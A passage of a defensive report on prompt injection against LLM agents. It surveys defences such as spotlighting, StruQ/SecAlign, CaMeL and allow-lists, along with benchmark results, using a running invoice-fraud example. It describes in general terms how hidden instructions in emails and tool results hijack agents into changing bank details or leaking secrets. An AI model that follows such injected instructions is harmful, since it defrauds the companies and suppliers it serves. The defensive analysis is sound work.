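Hines and colleagues at Microsoft developed this idea further in 2024 and called it spotlighting. Besides delimiters, they tried two ways of changing the document itself. In datamarking, software replaces the spaces between words with a special character, so "payable within 30 days" becomes "payable^within^30^days". The mark appears throughout the text, including in any sentence an attacker has added. In encoding, software converts the document into a code such as Base64, which the model must decode as it reads. Weaker models make mistakes in decoding,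 which is a serious drawback when the text contains amounts and account numbers.

Hines and colleagues reported that spotlighting cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2% in tests on OpenAI's GPT models. Spotlighting doesn't require training the model, so a company can add it to an agent built on someone else's model. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the document so that the model reads it last.

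### Training a model to rank instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text returned by tools. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to respond as if it had not seen any that conflicted. They reported that resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%, and that resistance to jailbreaks, which the training had not covered, rose by more than 30%.

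The ranking helps only when instructions conflict. If an invoice contains a request to change a supplier's bank details, the request conflicts with a system prompt that forbids the invoice agent from making such changes based on an invoice, but it looks compatible with a prompt that only tells the agent to keep supplier records up to date.

StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues published in 2024, puts a small program in front of the model. The program takes the instruction and the data as separate inputs, labels each with reserved tokens, and deletes anything in the data that resembles those tokens, so a sender cannot forge a label. The researchers then fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further, on examples in this format. Some examples had an extra command in the data and a target reply that ignored it. If the instruction were to extract the total from Northfield Paper's invoice,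 the target would be €1,840 whatever else the invoice asked for. StruQ reduced the success rate of simple handwritten attacks to about zero, but attacks that a computer had optimised against the model still often worked.

SecAlign, a successor from some of the same researchers, gives the model two replies to each attacked input. One reply carries out the developer's instruction, and the other obeys the injected command. Training lowers this quantity:

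L = −log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

x is the input with its injected command, y₊ is the good reply and y₋ is the bad one. π is the probability that the model now gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. L falls when the good reply becomes more likely than it was and the bad one less likely. StruQ's training only rewards the good reply, whereas SecAlign's also penalises the bad one. The first SecAlign paper reported attack success rates below 10%, including for attacks more sophisticated than those in the training data.

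### AgentDojo and attackers who adapt

Many defences for agents have been tested on AgentDojo, the older common benchmark, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. Its first version had 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and the agent uses working tools inside a simulation. An attack hides a command in something a tool returns, and succeeds if the simulated system ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with money in the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add their own attacks, but many researchers have run only the ones that came with it.

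In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Some of the defences address jailbreaks, and several are separate input classifiers. The attackers included three kinds of automated search and more than 500 people in an online competition. The automated attackers had plenty of computing power and could revise each attack based on the last result. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although rates near zero were originally reported for the majority.

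| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the data | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Fine-tuning on separated inputs | About zero for simple attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign, a 2025 version of SecAlign | Fine-tuning on pairs of replies | 2% | 96% |

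The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase, which is much easier than getting an agent to change a bank account and schedule a payment. The other three rows come from AgentDojo, where the attacker had to make the agent take an action.

Another defence, MELON, also failed. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since those calls must have come from the document. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. People were the strongest attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

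These attackers had advantages that a fraudster emailing an invoice would lack, most importantly feedback after each attempt. But StruQ and Meta SecAlign are public, so an attacker could practise on a private copy.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

If an agent follows the injected instructions in one of 100 test invoices, the attack success rate is 1%. That would be a fair forecast if criminals picked from the 100 at random but, as with filters, an attacker who learns which invoice worked will send only that one.

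Fixed attacks also become less useful as tests over time, because researchers collect texts that worked on the models of the day, and developers then use those texts, or similar ones, to design and train defences. A defence may then score well only because it recognises them, as Ye and colleagues' probes suggested. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with reported attack success rates near zero on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

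Adaptive tests can prove that a defence is broken but not that it is safe, because even a determined attacker may miss an attack that works.

Some testers try to keep their attacks from becoming outdated. Gray Swan, which runs public attack competitions, keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models score too well on them for the results to be informative.

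### Training against an attacker that keeps improving

Image recognition researchers had already encountered this problem. Training a model on a fixed set of attacks gave little lasting protection. Models became meaningfully robust only when training kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language-model version of this approach. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model to attack other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for finding text that made a defending model violate higher-priority instructions, then used the successful attacks to train GPT-5.6. One technique that had worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

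Willison (2026) wrote in June about a public challenge in which people emailed an AI assistant and tried to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules against acting on the content of emails. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. Willison, who has warned about prompt injection since naming it, concluded that the AI labs' training does appear to make these attacks much harder.

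### Results for current models

Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to injected instructions varied widely with the set-up. VentureBeat took its figures from the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, one attempt in six succeeded, and repeated attempts eventually broke most of the protection.

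Digital Applied (2026) gives a coding result from the June system card for Claude Fable 5, a newer Claude model. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate seen on Gray Swan's injection benchmark at the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two prompt injection results. The first comes from OpenAI's own GPT-Red tests. The second comes from Gray Swan, which tested the agent on coding, tool-calling and computer-use tasks with 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions earlier that year. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figure for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol.

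| Model | Test | Attempts | What counts as success | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | An attack gets through | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | The attack gets through | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | At least one attack gets through | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
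| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 200 | At least one attack gets through | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | The attack succeeds | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect-injection test | Average over single attempts | The model follows the injected instruction | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 per scenario | At least one harmful action, such as data theft or an unauthorised payment | 8.5% | OpenAI |
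| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect-injection test | Average over attempts | The model follows the injected instruction | 2.87% | Cross |

The tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts differ across the table, so it cannot show whether Claude or GPT is safer. Those choices matter a great deal, since Opus 4.6 has both the best and the worst figure.

OpenAI's own test may also overstate its models' resistance, because GPT-Red supplies attacks for both training and the test, and the two sets are probably similar. On that test, the failure rate fell about eighteenfold with GPT-6 Astra, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's attacks, it fell about threefold, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5%. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, since Gray Swan counts a scenario as broken if any of 15 attempts succeeds. Both tests still show a large improvement within one year.

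OpenAI also tested the models on a simulated message board filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. The messages resemble the stored text that an invoice agent may find in a CRM note or its own memory.

Resistance to injection can also vary with the model's price. If OpenAI used the same attacks in October as in September, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol obeyed an injection about 14 times as often as the flagship, Astra. A company that processes 50,000 documents a month has an obvious reason to choose the cheaper model, so it should check that model's figures rather than the flagship's.

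A robustness figure also applies only to the release that was tested. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had seen regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted the new models in response. The statement does not cover prompt injection, but it shows that robustness does not always improve from one version to the next.

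A model that resists injections can still pay the wrong person by mistake. In another test, set in realistic office software, OpenAI deliberately made the tasks hard with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3%, even with its default rules on when to ask the user for confirmation. It should do better on ordinary office work.

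### FrontierBreach and office work

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is the test closest to general back-office work. It adds attacks to tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic professional assignments. In one task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacks are adapted from ones PromptArmor's researchers have found, and are designed to steal data, deploy ransomware or make unauthorised changes to a system.

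| Model | Attack success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |

All the models took the same test at medium effort, a setting that limits how much they reason before acting, so comparing them is fair. However, the intervals of neighbouring models overlap, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the only pair whose intervals don't. PromptArmor labels the results "k=5", the usual notation for five runs of each case. The label doesn't show whether the percentages count single runs or cases that failed at least once in five, which would make a large difference to an accounts department.

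Results vary much more across the whole market. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the first 21 models tested, and in 91.4% of cases against xAI's Grok 4.5. The rate was 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This is further evidence, from attacks OpenAI did not write, that the newer model resists better.

PromptArmor sells AI security services and advertises the FrontierBreach test as having the highest attack success rates on leading models, so it has a reason to choose attacks that work. The test is therefore a useful check on laboratories' own figures, but a poor estimate of how often an ordinary hostile email succeeds.

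### NetInjectBench and support tickets

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks. These agents read tickets, alerts, logs, chat messages and runbooks (written procedures for routine problems and emergencies). Their tools let them fetch logs, search a runbook, open a ticket or change the network's configuration.

The benchmark has 130 scenarios, of which 80 contain an attack. Half of the attacks are blunt commands to ignore policy. The other half try to deceive the model with a fake manager's approval, emergency or vendor notice. In each scenario the model makes a single tool call, and an attack succeeds if that call is unsafe, for example, if it makes a configuration change that nobody has approved.

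With no defence, three small open models made an unsafe call in 82.5% of the 240 attack runs. A safety instruction in the prompt reduced the rate to 25.6%, and spotlighting reduced it to 18.3%. A second call to the model, which judged the proposed action without seeing the untrusted text, reduced it to 10.0%.

Spotlighting therefore still helps against attacks that do not adapt to it, but nearly one attack in five got through. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. They are more relevant to a company that runs a small model on its own computers to keep supplier data private.

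Shayoni and colleagues also tried a check outside the model. Ordinary software looked up each proposed change in the approval records and blocked it unless the device, the change and the time all matched. None of the 240 attacks succeeded, and every approved change went through. The check relies on attackers not being able to alter the approval records, just as the invoice agent's payment checks rely on a protected supplier master file.

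### What happens after 200 attempts

The earlier calculation for repeated attempts on a filter also applies to the whole agent. Suppose each hostile email has an independent 0.5% chance of getting the invoice agent to change a bank account. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p.

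| Success rate per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 15 attempts | After 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 33.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.2% | 63.3% |
| 3% | 3% | 36.7% | 99.8% |

The first and last rows are close to OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. Even a rate that looks negligible for one email is a serious risk if anyone can write to the address, because an attacker can send many emails.

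Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance can be lower than the formula gives. Repeated attempts do not help against a set-up that resists every attack. Suppose the success rate per attempt is 1% for half of all set-ups and zero for the other half. The average is still 0.5%, but after 200 attempts only about 43% of set-ups will have failed, compared with 63% under the simple formula.

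The screen-operating test of Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern. Each attempt had a 17.8% success rate. If attempts were independent, at least one would have succeeded in 86% of cases after 10 tries, and in practically all cases after 200. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been far harder to break than others.

Attackers also differ in skill. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026 that covered attacks of all kinds, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 of 4,508 participants succeeded even once. A company that has withstood 200 clumsy emails has therefore learned little about what a skilled attacker could do. The same caution applies to the email challenge on Opus 4.6. If its 6,000 attempts had been independent and equally good, the result would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but many of them were probably variations on the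 same few ideas.

The true chance can also be higher than the formula gives, because attackers learn from failure. If the success rate is 0.5% for the first 100 attempts and 2% for the next 100, the chance of at least one success rises to about 92%. Attackers need some feedback to learn, and the invoice agent may provide it by emailing the sender a payment date or a reason for rejection.

As with public filters, an attacker can practise privately, using a rough copy of the agent built with a rented model. The first email a company receives may then be the attacker's two-hundredth version. Once a text works, the attacker can send it to every company that uses the same model in a similar way. These companies would then tend to suffer losses at the same time, even if each had measured a low average rate of successful attacks.

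## Limiting what the agent can do with a hostile document

Even the most resistant current models occasionally follow injected instructions, so a company has to plan for when its agent does. David C advises companies to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that applies fixed rules to the agent's actions, instead of only trying to keep hostile text away from the model. Some of these safeguards remove access the agent never needed. Others separate the model that reads an invoice from the one that acts on it, which usually means the agent completes fewer tasks.

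### Least privilege for the five tools

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its present task needs. The example company's agent has far more than that:

| Tool | Access in the simplest version | Access the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Any message | The one message it is working on |
| Look up a supplier | Every supplier's record | The record and open orders of the supplier concerned |
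| Change a supplier's bank details | Any supplier, any account | None, because an employee makes these changes elsewhere |
| Schedule a payment | Any supplier, any amount | One payment against a matched order, up to the amount still owed |
| Send an email | Any recipient, any text | A fixed template, sent to the supplier's address on file |

Even if a forged Northfield Paper invoice completely fools the model, the agent can no longer change the account on file. Any payment therefore goes to the real Northfield, and the record checks limit it to what the company still owes. The confirmation email also goes to Northfield's address on file and may alert the supplier to an invoice it never sent.

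OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends working out the worst an agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The original agent could pay any amount to a thief. With the narrower access, the worst it could do is pay Northfield, perhaps on the wrong date, for paper the company received.

Narrow access also limits mistakes the agent makes without a hostile document. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. Payment software that requires an open order would block the renewal.

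### Separate credentials and allow-lists

Tools log in to a company's systems with credentials, such as keys or access tokens. If all five tools shared one credential for the accounting system, that credential would need permission to edit suppliers and make payments. Only the lookup tool's code would then prevent a lookup from changing a record. With a separate credential for each operation, the accounting system itself rejects any change requested with the lookup credential. Staff can also withdraw the payment credential without stopping lookups.

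OpenAI advises companies to issue credentials that expire quickly and work only for one task and system, and to keep them out of the context window. It also warns that permissions can grow unnoticed. An update may add a write action to a connector that could previously only read data, so someone should review the new action before the agent can use it. Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can both read private records and email outsiders can leak those records.

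A hijacked agent with a valid payment credential is still a confused deputy, because the credential works for improper payments as well as proper ones. The company therefore also has to restrict where the agent can send money and messages. An allow-list names the permitted destinations and blocks all others. For payments, the list can be the accounts in the supplier master file, provided the agent cannot edit that file.

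The list of addresses an agent can email needs to be narrower than many companies might expect. In the October 2026 invoice campaign, the hidden instruction told agents to forward the message to an address at the target company, so a list that included every colleague would have allowed it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about email assistants. Treating internal messages as safe would stop data from leaving the company, but it would not stop a message asking a coworker to approve something. The invoice agent only needs to write to the supplier whose invoice it is processing.

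An allow-list also does not check the content of messages. If the attacker is a registered supplier, and therefore a permitted recipient, a hijacked agent could send them a competitor's prices. A message template with fields only for an invoice number and a payment date prevents this.

### Privileges that follow the author of the text

David C quotes a rule from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has.

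Anyone can email an invoice to the accounts department, but an outsider cannot read supplier records or schedule a payment. Under a strict reading of the rule, an agent that has read the invoice may therefore only submit a payment request. Other software, which has not read the invoice, must then check the request and make the payment.

The rule becomes stricter when the context window holds text from several parties. Northfield and a rival stationer may each ask about their own orders, but not about the other's. An agent that has read emails from both should therefore have access to neither set of orders. Starting a new session for each document avoids this problem.

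### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less strict, because an agent that reads outsiders' text may keep some access that the outsiders lack. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

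A new session begins with a fresh context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta calls for supervision by human approval or another reliable check.

The invoice agent has all three. It reads emails from strangers, has access to supplier records and the payment system, and can both move money and write to outsiders. Removing property A would mean accepting invoices only from trusted senders, which fails when a fraudster has taken over a supplier's mailbox. Removing B would leave the agent without the records it needs. The company can instead split the work in either of these ways:

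| Design | Part | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive access | C: changes or outside messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Invoice agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare and release | Preparing agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prepare and release | Payment software with no language model | Checked fields only | Yes | Yes |
| Read and pay | Reading agent | Yes | No | No |
| Read and pay | Paying agent | Checked fields only | Yes | Yes |

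In "prepare and release", an agent reads the invoice and the supplier's record and writes a proposed payment, which has no effect by itself. Ordinary software compares the proposal with the order and the delivery record, then releases the payment or passes the proposal to an employee. The model can still use its judgement on an unusual invoice, but a hijacked model can write the employee a misleading explanation, similar to the manipulated summaries Barracuda described.

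"Read and pay" uses the separation that Jacob and colleagues tested. A reading agent with no tools passes fixed fields to a paying agent, which looks up the supplier, schedules the payment and sends the confirmation without seeing the invoice. The fields must be narrow, because a 200-character note would put untrusted text back into the paying agent's context window and give it all three properties again.

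An agent can also change its permissions partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The rule counts the kinds of access an agent has, regardless of amount, so an agent that can pay €50 a day and one that can pay €5 million both have property C. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design can satisfy it and still fail, for example because a user approves a warning without reading it.

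### Design patterns for document work

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out more detailed ways to divide an agent. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model can offer reliable protection, so each of their six patterns limits what the agent can do. Four of them suit document work:

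| Pattern | How an invoice agent could use it | What a hostile document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads the email | Change values within those calls, such as an amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model examines each file and returns a yes or no, and a later step combines the answers | Change the answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | A planning model uses the extracted due date as a named variable, without seeing its value | Put a false date in the variable |
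| Code-then-execute | The agent writes a complete program before any document is opened | Supply false values to the program |

The other two patterns, action-selector and context-minimisation, are mainly for chatbots, where the user may be the attacker.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that searches for files containing the month's invoices and emails the information to an accounting department. If one model read every file, instructions in a hostile file could make it open other files and send them to the attacker. If a separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no, those instructions can only cause the hostile file to be marked as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by submitting a fake invoice.

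CV screening works in a similar way. A separate model scores each CV, and ordinary software ranks the scores. A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV may still raise their own score, but cannot lower anyone else's. The employer gives up free-form comparisons between candidates. However, a model that has seen no CVs can write a summary template for software to fill with values such as years of experience.

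Plan-then-execute gives only partial protection. If an assistant's plan is to read an email, search the mailbox and reply, an injection cannot add a payment, but it can still influence what the assistant searches for and what goes into the reply. The dual LLM pattern has a similar weakness. The quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text, has no tools, but any message it drafts may contain a false request or another injection for whoever reads it next. For this reason, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns.

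### CaMeL, step by step

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a working code-then-execute system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as a combination of Willison's dual LLM pattern and data-flow tracking, also called information-flow control.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay Northfield's latest invoice if it matches the order, and then to email Northfield the payment date. CaMeL would handle the request in these steps:

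1. A planning model, called the privileged LLM, reads the employee's request but none of the documents. It writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches Northfield's email without showing it to the planning model.
3. The quarantined LLM, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the invoice number and amount in a fixed format.
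4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function. The function receives the tool's name, the values and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. TechSpot reports that the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm an action.

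In simplified form, the plan might look like this:

```
message  = find_email("Northfield Paper")
invoice  = quarantined_reader(message, InvoiceFields)
supplier = look_up_supplier("Northfield Paper")
order    = supplier.open_order

if invoice.amount == order.amount_due:
    schedule_payment(supplier.number, invoice.number,
                     order.amount_due, order.due_date)
    send_payment_notice(supplier.email, order.due_date)
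```

If the invoice also contains a request to change Northfield's bank details, only the quarantined model reads it. The program has no call that changes bank details, and the quarantined model's output cannot add one. If the hostile text makes the quarantined model return €18,400 as the amount, the comparison fails and no payment goes out.

The labels protect against a less careful plan. If the planning model had passed `invoice.amount` straight to the payment tool, the label would have shown that the figure came from an email, and the policy could have refused the call.

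A policy that refused every payment influenced by an email would also block genuine invoices such as Northfield's. The invoice number in this program comes from the email, and the payment depends on the email too, because it happens only if the two amounts match. The company would have to write a policy that accepts an invoice number from an email and a payment that depends on a successful match, but refuses an amount or a payee from the same source.

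### How much CaMeL stops, and at what cost

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each combination three times, with two models.

| Model | Tasks completed without attack, policies off | Tasks completed without attack, policies on | Successful attacks, policies off | Successful attacks, policies on |
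|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

The attack figures cover only the runs that finished. On this benchmark, separating the planner from the reader stopped nearly every attack, even with the policies off. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan. Turning the policies on stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

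With only 16 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way. The attacks also came from a fixed set, and Garby and colleagues have a system that competes with CaMeL. But CaMeL also did poorly in another study they cite, where its policies limited it to completing 7 of 21 tasks in AgentDojo's simulated chat workspace.

An employee's request can undo the separation, as happened in two of the attacks that succeeded with policies off. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that turned each instruction in the file into the matching tool call, so whoever wrote the file controlled the tools again. Asking an invoice agent to "do whatever this email asks" could have the same effect.

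Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that lets the planning model make exceptions to strict policies. Before any document is opened, the planning model may mark particular untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the tasks. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

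### What CaMeL leaves open

That payment case shows a general limit of information-flow control. When the user lets a document decide who gets paid, a genuine instruction and a forged one have the same source and the same label, so the software can only allow both or refuse both. The same case came up in CaMeL's own tests, and the CaMeL paper excludes it from the attacks the system is meant to stop. An invoice agent can mostly avoid it by taking the payee from the master file, but labels cannot show whether a supplier delivered the goods it charged for.

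Strict policies give some protection against false data. In Choi and colleagues' study, data-flow tracking stopped all the attacks, and Lim and colleagues identify that tracking as CaMeL's. It rejects untrusted values whether or not they are true.

CaMeL also relies on the employee's request being trustworthy. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that attackers can influence that request through phishing or other deception. For instance, an employee who pastes a paragraph from a supplier's email into the request gives the supplier's words to the planning model.

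Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security start-up, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools will accumulate duplicated and inconsistent rules. The example company has only five tools, so its policies would be manageable, but the exceptions for invoice numbers and matched amounts show how much detail even one tool can require. Tallam and Miller also say that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls.

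The interpreter can contain errors as well. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer string could make it count as trusted. They also found that private information could leak through a variable that the program left unchanged, because CaMeL adds a label only when a program changes a variable, and the absence of a change can also reveal information. They therefore wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that labels in it cannot disappear in these ways.

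CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, while the program is running. A plan may therefore do a lot of work before the interpreter refuses its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan in advance against rules such as this one:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step of every possible run", and a tainted value is one from an untrusted source. The rule forbids any plan in which the program could send money with an untrusted recipient or amount. If a plan breaks the rule, the checker produces an example run that breaks it, and the planning model uses that example to revise the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified treatment of loops can make the checker reject some safe plans.

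### Closed destinations in "The Framing Gap"

Building a full CaMeL system is a large project, but much simpler measures can provide some of its protection. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared two such measures with training a model to resist injections. The test agent held a secret token and had to summarise a web page written by an attacker. An attack succeeded if the agent sent the token to any address except one trusted host, or revealed it in its reply.

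OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, refused all the openly worded attacks. When Rahman and Kim presented the same leak as a routine technical requirement, it succeeded 40% of the time. They then tested defences on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the reworded attacks:

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Web page in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected commands | 32.5% |
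| Allow-list of destinations | 0% |
| Planner and reader kept separate | 0% |

Identical runs in another part of the study differed by about 13 percentage points, so the top three rows do not show that SecAlign made things worse. Rahman and Kim also checked that they had set SecAlign up properly. It blocked a standard injection in all 20 attempts, while the untrained model followed the injection every time. SecAlign resisted one kind of attack, but that protection did not carry over to an agent with tools and a secret.

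The two zero results follow largely from the designs. An allow-list that permits only the trusted host blocks every other address, however the attacker words the request. In the split agent, the reader had no access to the secret and the planner had no access to the page. However, Rahman and Kim report one planner error in 100 runs. The split agent produced a good summary in 9 of 10 clean runs, but summarising a page is an easy case because the plan does not depend on what the page contains.

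The agent made only one decision per test, the secret was fake, and the planner/reader split was much simpler than CaMeL, so the study is weak evidence of how often a current model would leak data from a real accounts department. It is stronger evidence for choosing an allow-list over a filter that searches outgoing data for the secret. The filter failed when the model encoded the secret in a form the filter did not recognise, whereas the allow-list did not need to recognise the secret. The allow-list's drawback is that it blocks legitimate messages to new addresses, but an invoice agent that writes only to registered suppliers sends few of these.

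### ROPE and SPILLWAY

Two systems from the second half of 2026 try to keep the agent more useful by checking only the values that could do harm, such as a payee or an email recipient. The agent can otherwise choose each step as it goes.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model, called a router, to set the rules for each task. The router reads the user's request and other trusted information, but no outside documents, and specifies where each sensitive value may come from: the request itself, a source the user named, or the user's own protected records. Before a payment, ordinary software checks that the payee appears in one of the permitted sources, and the wording of a hostile document cannot change that check.

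Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require an agent to change its plan. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time without a defence and 0.3% with ROPE. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 46.7% to 36.7% with ROPE. CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks.

In one of the failed tasks, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it according to the instructions in the bill. The agent found the right account and amount, but ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. It would have blocked a forged account number for the same reason. In 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked something, the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. An accounts department that registers its suppliers in advance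 would have this problem mostly with new suppliers.

ROPE's results also depend on a capable router. When Ma and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3 Flash as the router, the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. Forbidding the router to relax any default rule cut the rate to zero for every router they tried, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks with the three cheaper routers.

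SPILLWAY, which takes permitted destinations from typed fields in tool results, has no router. Lim and colleagues also ran ROPE in their AgentDojo tests, with the same three small models:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 30.5% |
| ROPE, with the agent's own model as router | 39.5% | 0.5% |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 0% |

The comparison puts ROPE at a disadvantage because small models route poorly. The gap was smaller with ROPE's intended router. On AgentDojo, agents under attack completed 53.0% of tasks with ROPE and 61.2% with SPILLWAY. SPILLWAY also added less than one model call per task on average, whereas three other defences in the study added between 2 and 14.

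Some of SPILLWAY's text-cleaning rules match the wording of AgentDojo's standard attack, which could inflate SPILLWAY's score. With one of the models, however, the destination check still blocked every attack when the text cleaning was not used. Of a separate set of 144 banking attacks, which other researchers had optimised against a different defence, 1.4% succeeded.

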